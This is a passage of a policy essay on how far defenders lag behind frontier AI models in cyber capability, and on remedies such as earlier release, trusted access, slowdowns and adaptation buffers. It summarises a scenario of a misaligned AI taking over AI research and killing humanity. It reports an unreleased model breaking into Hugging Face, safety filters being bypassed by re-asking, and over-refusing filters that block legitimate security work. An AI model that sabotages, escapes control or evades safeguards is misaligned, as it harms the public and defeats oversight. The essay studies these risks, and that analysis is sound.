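If all three models faced the same network, none of these caveats explains the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors, which matters most for the lag. GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed, dates from July. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which always succeeded, about two months later, on 3 September.

### How a modest gap can decide a task

Other tests of the same two OpenAI models show a smaller difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and from CyScenarioBench, which tests whether they can carry out a whole attack.

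| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded roughly twice as often as the older model on most of these tests, and it did much better on the easy challenges. Both models failed the elite challenges, but having the newer one was decisive on Zero Energy. Because the gap varied so much by task, an average over many tasks might mislead someone into expecting an older model to do every job somewhat worse.

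Long tasks produce sharp thresholds because a single failure can ruin the whole attempt. Suppose an attack needs 20 consecutive steps. A model that completes each step 80% of the time finishes the attack in about 1% of attempts (0.8^20). At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. In a test of single steps, the improvement from 80% to 99% might look modest.

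Models can often retry a failed step, which makes the threshold less sharp. On The Last Ones, an easier simulated network, AISI found that models kept getting further as it let them process more text, up to 100 million tokens. A defender can therefore make up part of a capability gap by using more computing power, but only if the older model has some chance of succeeding at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure suggests that it faced at least one step it could not do, or one so difficult that repeated attempts would not justify the computing power.

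Thresholds can also favour the defender, because once a model sorts alerts accurately enough for staff to handle the rest, a more capable one adds little. High scores on tests in artificial settings also may not carry over to real work. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* gives this as a reason for trying frontier models in its own departments' cyber defence.

### Two tasks for a six-month-old model

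Suppose that in December 2026 a company with a network like Zero Energy discovers an intrusion and has to work out from 17,000 log entries what the intruder did. The company's newest AI model dates from early that summer.

The older model will probably be good enough. Hugging Face did this job in July with GLM-5.2, whose hacking ability was then roughly five months behind that of closed models. Suppose the company's model leaves 340 doubtful entries for people to check and the newest model would leave 170. At a minute per entry, staff would spend less than three extra hours checking, whereas if the company applied for a better model that morning, approval could take days.

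The same company also wants to know whether an intruder could get from its office computers to its research systems. It has permission to use GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, but the model finds no route in a dozen searches. If the network resembles Zero Energy, a route exists and the model missed it every time.

This failure can be worse than having no test. Suppose the company put the chance of a route at 50% before the test. If its model always finds a route that exists, a clean result reduces that chance to zero. If the model never finds one, the chance is still 50%, but the managers may now believe that the network is safe and cancel other work on it. GPT-6 Astra could have found the route in about two days for a median cost of $429. Few companies with a research network would struggle to pay that, so the obstacle is permission to use the model for such work.

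| Feature | Reconstructing the intrusion | Looking for an unknown route |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A known event in a fixed set of logs | Any combination of weaknesses in the network |
| Checking the answer | Staff can compare each claim with the log | Staff can test a route the model finds, but not its claim that none exists |
| Time pressure | Hours | None until attackers have a model that can find the route |
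| Novelty | Mostly familiar signs of attack | The route may need a method that nobody has described |

During the intrusion, a weaker tool that already works is better than a stronger one that arrives next week. The search for a route can wait for the stronger one, but only until attackers can do the search too. Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking abilities like GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, based on a usual lag of four to six months. Counting from 3 September, that lag would end between January and March. A company that got GPT-6 Astra six months after its release would start looking in early March, perhaps after the first attackers. In that case, it would have to make its repairs while under attack. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* already warns that AI tools find and exploit flaws too fast for the traditional patching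 cycle.

The older model could also fail at the first task if an attack is unfamiliar. During the Zero Energy runs, both Astra models built their own tools and worked in ways that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. If an intruder used such a model, an older model reading the logs might classify an important entry as routine, and the staff would not know to check it. An intruder could also plant false entries to mislead the older model. GLM-5.2 separated real damage from decoys at Hugging Face, but a stronger opponent may leave more convincing decoys.

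## What would shorten the lag, and what would it cost?

A company that gets GPT-6 Astra six months late may have to search its network for weaknesses while attackers do the same. OpenAI could have helped by releasing the model sooner or approving more defenders for early access. Slower AI progress would also help, because the company would have less to catch up on. However, a remedy that protects people from criminals can leave them worse prepared for a dangerous frontier system, and vice versa.

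### Earlier public release

Developers could shorten the release lag for everyone by selling a model as soon as their own staff start to use it. *Beware delaying public deployment* bases its case for this on the risk that a model used for AI research can shape its successor's aims before anyone tests that successor for release. The post illustrates this risk with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which Agent-4 takes over all AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December, company and government leaders defer to that successor. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030, and a safety test that year would come far too late.

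Holding a model back from the public while staff keep using it does not prevent this, and it weakens the people who might. Outside researchers must do safety work with an older model, the public underestimates what AI can do, and company insiders gain power over everyone else. The post guesses that a limited release to partners, as in Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of a public one.

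The post therefore raises concerns about laws that attach duties to public release, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. This criticism is weaker for SB 53, which also covers extensive internal use. The post raises a similar concern about making developers liable for harm, on the grounds that an internal model does no direct harm. But weeks later, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, so liability could give companies a reason to be careful with internal models too.

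Earlier release would give criminals the model on the same day as everyone else. Few of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview had patches by April 2026, so a public release in February could have been very damaging. The post accepts that a large gap between internal and public models may favour vetted defenders in the near term, but argues that the gap is fragile. If public models are a year behind and a thief publishes a current one, defenders face a year of progress at once. The post also suggests that the worst misuse may involve technologies that far more capable AI has yet to invent. In that case, today's specific defences matter less than how well society has adapted to AI in general. This argument is speculative, and acting on it would do little to protect a hospital that criminals could attack next month.

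Safeguards allow a compromise. Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that it knew would refuse some legitimate security work, but people could use the model for almost everything else. An earlier release with even cruder filters would have given overseers and the public a near-frontier tool while offering criminals less help with hacking. But the filters would have refused more legitimate work by security teams outside the vetted schemes, and people might have found a way round them, as researchers reportedly did with Anthropic's in June.

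Rivals would benefit as well. Suppose earlier release cuts a defender's lag from three months to one but speeds up the whole field by 20%. The defender's capability gap still shrinks, from 3.75 ECI points to 1.5. But a dangerous capability that was two years away is now only 20 months away, so everyone has four months less to prepare. Developers could block the use of public models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to try, but this may be hard to do without hindering outside safety researchers, who train and study models themselves.

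### Release before internal research use

The post goes further in a footnote, recommending that a company publicly release each model that can do all or nearly all of AI research before using it to develop the next. This would reduce the delay. If the company waits 60 days after release, a defender who needs 60 days to put the model to work will have it running when research on the successor begins. The rule would have less effect on the speed of progress, because the company's researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

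One objection is that a company should use a model itself before releasing it to outsiders, to learn how it behaves. The post gives this some weight but favors using the model first in settings where less is at stake than in AI research. If a model is too dangerous for any use, changing the order of deployment doesn't help. Such a model may even be too dangerous to train, since someone could steal it or it might persuade people to deploy it.

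No company is likely to adopt this rule alone, because it would be giving its rivals a model that can do AI research while forbidding its own staff to use it for that.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research on its successors is a small step in this direction. But Anthropic has also paused general release, so the public can't use the model during those two weeks. Giving outside evaluators and vetted security teams access on the first day would put them two weeks ahead of the staff who build the next model, while criminals would still have to wait.

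### Slower development

Slowing development would narrow the capability gap without shortening the lag. At half the pace, a three-month lag would leave a gap of under two ECI points instead of 3.75.

In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and the much faster progress of AI since the summer, which came mainly from AI helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability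 could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment.

An extra year would also give slow-moving defenders such as hospitals more time to install fixes.

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, then moves to limits agreed on by companies and governments in democratic countries, and then to coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would add risk assessments, testing and audits, and "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable. Slowing down would harm people by delaying cures, and he has a personal reason to feel this because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

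The main objection to a slowdown is that others may not join it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. He supports restrictions on advanced chips, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. These measures might allow time for a slowdown, but they would also slow the development of the Chinese open-weight models that many defenders run.

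Neither government welcomed the plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and that China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help after an accident, but it would not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

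Others think the plan asks too little of Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that the company is still racing towards superintelligence and so encourages others to race. Amodei argues in defence that a leading company can draw the rest of the industry towards safer practices. But he admits that this also works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front. If only the leader slowed down, defenders who rely on its competitors would lag less far behind it, but a less careful company might take the lead.

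The pauses of autumn 2026 gave outside defenders no better tools. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra left its customers with the previous model for nearly two more months. The lag grew if OpenAI's staff kept using the rejected model, but changed little if they stopped. Anthropic's pause applies to general release, so defenders who depend on it fall another day behind for every day that Anthropic's staff use the unreleased models. But both decisions also kept the new models from criminals, which gave maintainers more time for repairs.

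Anthropic's 14-day wait hardly slows progress. Suppose a new model arrives every 60 days and makes research 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI, while its predecessor made it 1.8 times as fast. Using the predecessor for the first 14 days lowers the average speedup from 1.9 to about 1.88.

### Wider trusted access

Approving more defenders for early access shortens their lag without giving the model to everyone. On 3 September, the day it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI pledged $1 billion to bring Daybreak to defenders with small budgets. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists who can apply:

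- water, wastewater and electricity providers
- state and local governments
- community and regional banks
- nonprofits and open-source maintainers
- other organisations with limited security resources

The programme started in the United States, and OpenAI meant to extend it to partner countries within weeks. On 23 September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine, whose incident-response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents the year before.

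OpenAI wants recipients to use up the $1 billion in six months, by early March 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) points out that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products. The credit will cost the company less than $1 billion if it charges more for its models than they cost to run. A water utility that builds its security work around Daybreak will need another way to pay once the credit runs out.

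$1 billion spread evenly over 10,000 organisations would give each one $100,000. OpenAI spent nearly $1,300 per potential issue on the Linux kernel, and at that rate each organisation could pay to investigate about 77 issues. This might be plenty for a small utility, provided it has someone to install the repairs.

Before the pledge, OpenAI had offered American states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and assistance after attacks on water systems. OpenAI says teams used this help to review code and settings, and to write and verify patches, without interrupting the water supply. The larger programme needs results like these, but the company does not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they repaired.

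Much of what OpenAI has reported since September measures how widely its tools and outreach have spread. When it announced the pledge, 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had approval for Daybreak, including security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. Partners were launching more than 35 products and services that contained its cyber models. A meeting for utilities drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia who together serve over half the American population, but attending a meeting does not in itself make a water supply more secure.

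OpenAI has also started a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat intelligence with thousands of American public bodies, including schools and public hospitals. The pilot combines access to Daybreak with training and hands-on help, which suits defenders who have no security specialists. OpenAI has not said how many took part at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* reports that the pilot will grow once the partners have developed a repeatable approach.

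The clearest results come from larger organizations with more expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes flaws that ENISA and CERT Polska found using the company's models and that vendors have since fixed. Half of the six months has passed, but there appears to be no comparable public record for small utilities, or of how much of the $1 billion they have used.

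#### Leaks and favouritism

Each new account gives thieves another way in. Suppose an approved organisation has a 0.1% chance of losing control of its account each year. With 200 organisations, roughly the size of Glasswing in June, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 18%. With Daybreak's 2,000, it is about 86%.

But a stolen account does far less damage than a stolen model. The developer can watch for unusual requests and close the account, and the thief never gets the model's parameters. Developers can also give weaker defenders a finished list of patches, as Anthropic does through Claude Security, instead of direct access that could be stolen. These precautions make wider access a reasonable risk for most defensive tools, though less so for models that can attack power grids.

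Trusted access also tends to favour large firms over volunteer maintainers, a complaint O'Shei made about GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's programme partly addresses this by reserving help for organisations without large firms' budgets, but those organisations still have to hear about the programme, apply, and find time to act on the results.

A vetting scheme for hospitals and software companies could easily overlook other useful defenders. For example, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* describes a security researcher who uses frontier models to learn how AI's skills at persuasion and finding vulnerabilities are changing. He worries that restrictions on American models will make it harder to anticipate threats as Chinese models improve. The scheme also leaves out the general public.

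### Open-weight models on defenders' own machines

A defender who downloads an open-weight model can keep using it without anyone's permission. That would have mattered in June, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. On short hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, which performed about as well overall, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, making the closed model about 45 times as expensive. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so they exclude the hardware and staff that a team needs to run a model itself.

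Attackers have the same independence. They can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor them, ban them or take back their copies. Even with its safeguards in place, DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused a task from AISI's testers, who got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

This is a reason for developers to be careful about releasing a model's parameters, but not for defenders to avoid models that are already public. A hospital that declines to use GLM-5.2 does not stop criminals from using it. If a developer delays publishing a new model's parameters, defenders with access to closed models get more time to make repairs, but those who rely on open ones wait longer for a better tool.

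For overseers, the main advantage is that the company they are checking does not control the model. An evaluator who suspects a frontier model of sabotage might not want to rely on that model, or its close relatives, to analyze the evidence. Some safety research also requires direct access to a model's parameters. The drawback is that overseers face a larger capability gap.

### Using the time before capabilities spread

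Even if developers restrict their models, others will eventually be able to build equivalents. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the performance p that a developer gets for an investment i as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into computation, and f_a converts computation into performance. Hardware and algorithms both improve, so each year the same money buys better performance and any given level of performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If a dangerous capability that costs $1 billion today became cheaper at the same rate, it would cost $5 million in four years. Language models may not follow the same trend, but one company claimed in 2022 to have matched GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 price.

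A policy can target either the most capable models of the day, which always need enormous computing clusters, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Restrictions on a fixed capability have to cover more people every year. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect because soil contains traces of uranium.

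Toner proposes using the *adaptation buffer*, the limited time before a capability spreads when people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's abilities on 7 April 2026, and the open-weight Amazon Ergo matched Fable 5's general score 240 days later. If that score were a good guide to hacking skill, the buffer would have lasted about eight months. A hospital that takes 471 days to install a fix would have needed nearly twice as long.

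There are two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability for a limited time, or people can learn earlier that it is coming. An early warning has much smaller downsides than an early release. If Anthropic had published its test results when staff began using the model in February, defenders might have had up to 42 more days of warning, and nobody outside the company would have got the model itself. The real gain could have been smaller, because the early version may not have shown the same abilities.

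Defenders can use the time even without the newest AI. Toner suggests teaching infrastructure operators about coming threats and planning how to recover from major attacks. Her examples for defending against biological weapons include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks earlier. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

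Pilz and colleagues add that leading developers can use their better models for defence more effectively in some fields than in others. For example, even an excellent model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The advantage is also smaller against a hostile state than against an individual. It shrinks where better models stop being more useful, though a leading developer could still run more copies than its opponents.

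Supporters of strict controls reply that preparation is not enough when a single attack could kill millions. They would track advanced chips, secure the models against theft, and require strong safeguards. Toner accepts the danger but thinks indefinite control would be oppressive and ineffective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear controls required a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They were somewhat enforceable only because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. Cutting-edge AI similarly depends on computing clusters, but the computing power needed for a given capability soon falls sharply.

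Falling costs also limit what a long pause can achieve. Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work best while only a few developers can build the dangerous models. As more developers gain that ability, governments would need global agreement and strict oversight of computing power, and even those measures might fail.

Toner doubts that buffers will suffice if AI advances very fast. If AI progress doubled in speed, a 240-day buffer would shrink to 120 days, but a town council would still take just as long to approve its budget. Her argument also excludes the danger of an AI takeover. A misaligned frontier system could be dangerous before its capabilities spread to other systems.

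### Where the remedies conflict

Delaying a release slows criminals, but it also slows the people who might stop a misaligned frontier system. Developers can reduce this problem by giving outside overseers and vetted security teams access before the public, but the public then depends on the people the developer chooses.

| Remedy | Against human attackers | Against a misaligned frontier system | Conflict or main cost |
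|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying release while internal use continues | Helps for weeks or months | Harms, because outsiders fall further behind | Direct conflict |
| Earlier public release | Harms at first, though safeguards limit the damage | Helps outsiders to notice and respond | Ends vetted defenders' head start and helps rivals |
| Release before internal research use | Same near-term harm as earlier release | Helps if defenders can adopt the model before research on the successor starts | Same conflict, and hard for one company to do alone |
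| Slower development | Helps, if rivals also slow down | Helps by narrowing the gap and allowing more safety research | Little conflict, but delays AI's benefits and may give a less careful rival the lead |
| Wider trusted access | Helps approved defenders and users of the software they repair | Helps only if it includes overseers | Leaves out the public and adds some risk of leaks |
| Open-weight models | Gives both sides the same tool | Gives overseers an independent but weaker tool | Attackers keep every model permanently |
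| Adaptation buffers | Help if defenders finish their repairs in time | Help little | Conflict if developers lengthen the buffer by delaying release, but not if they publish early warnings |
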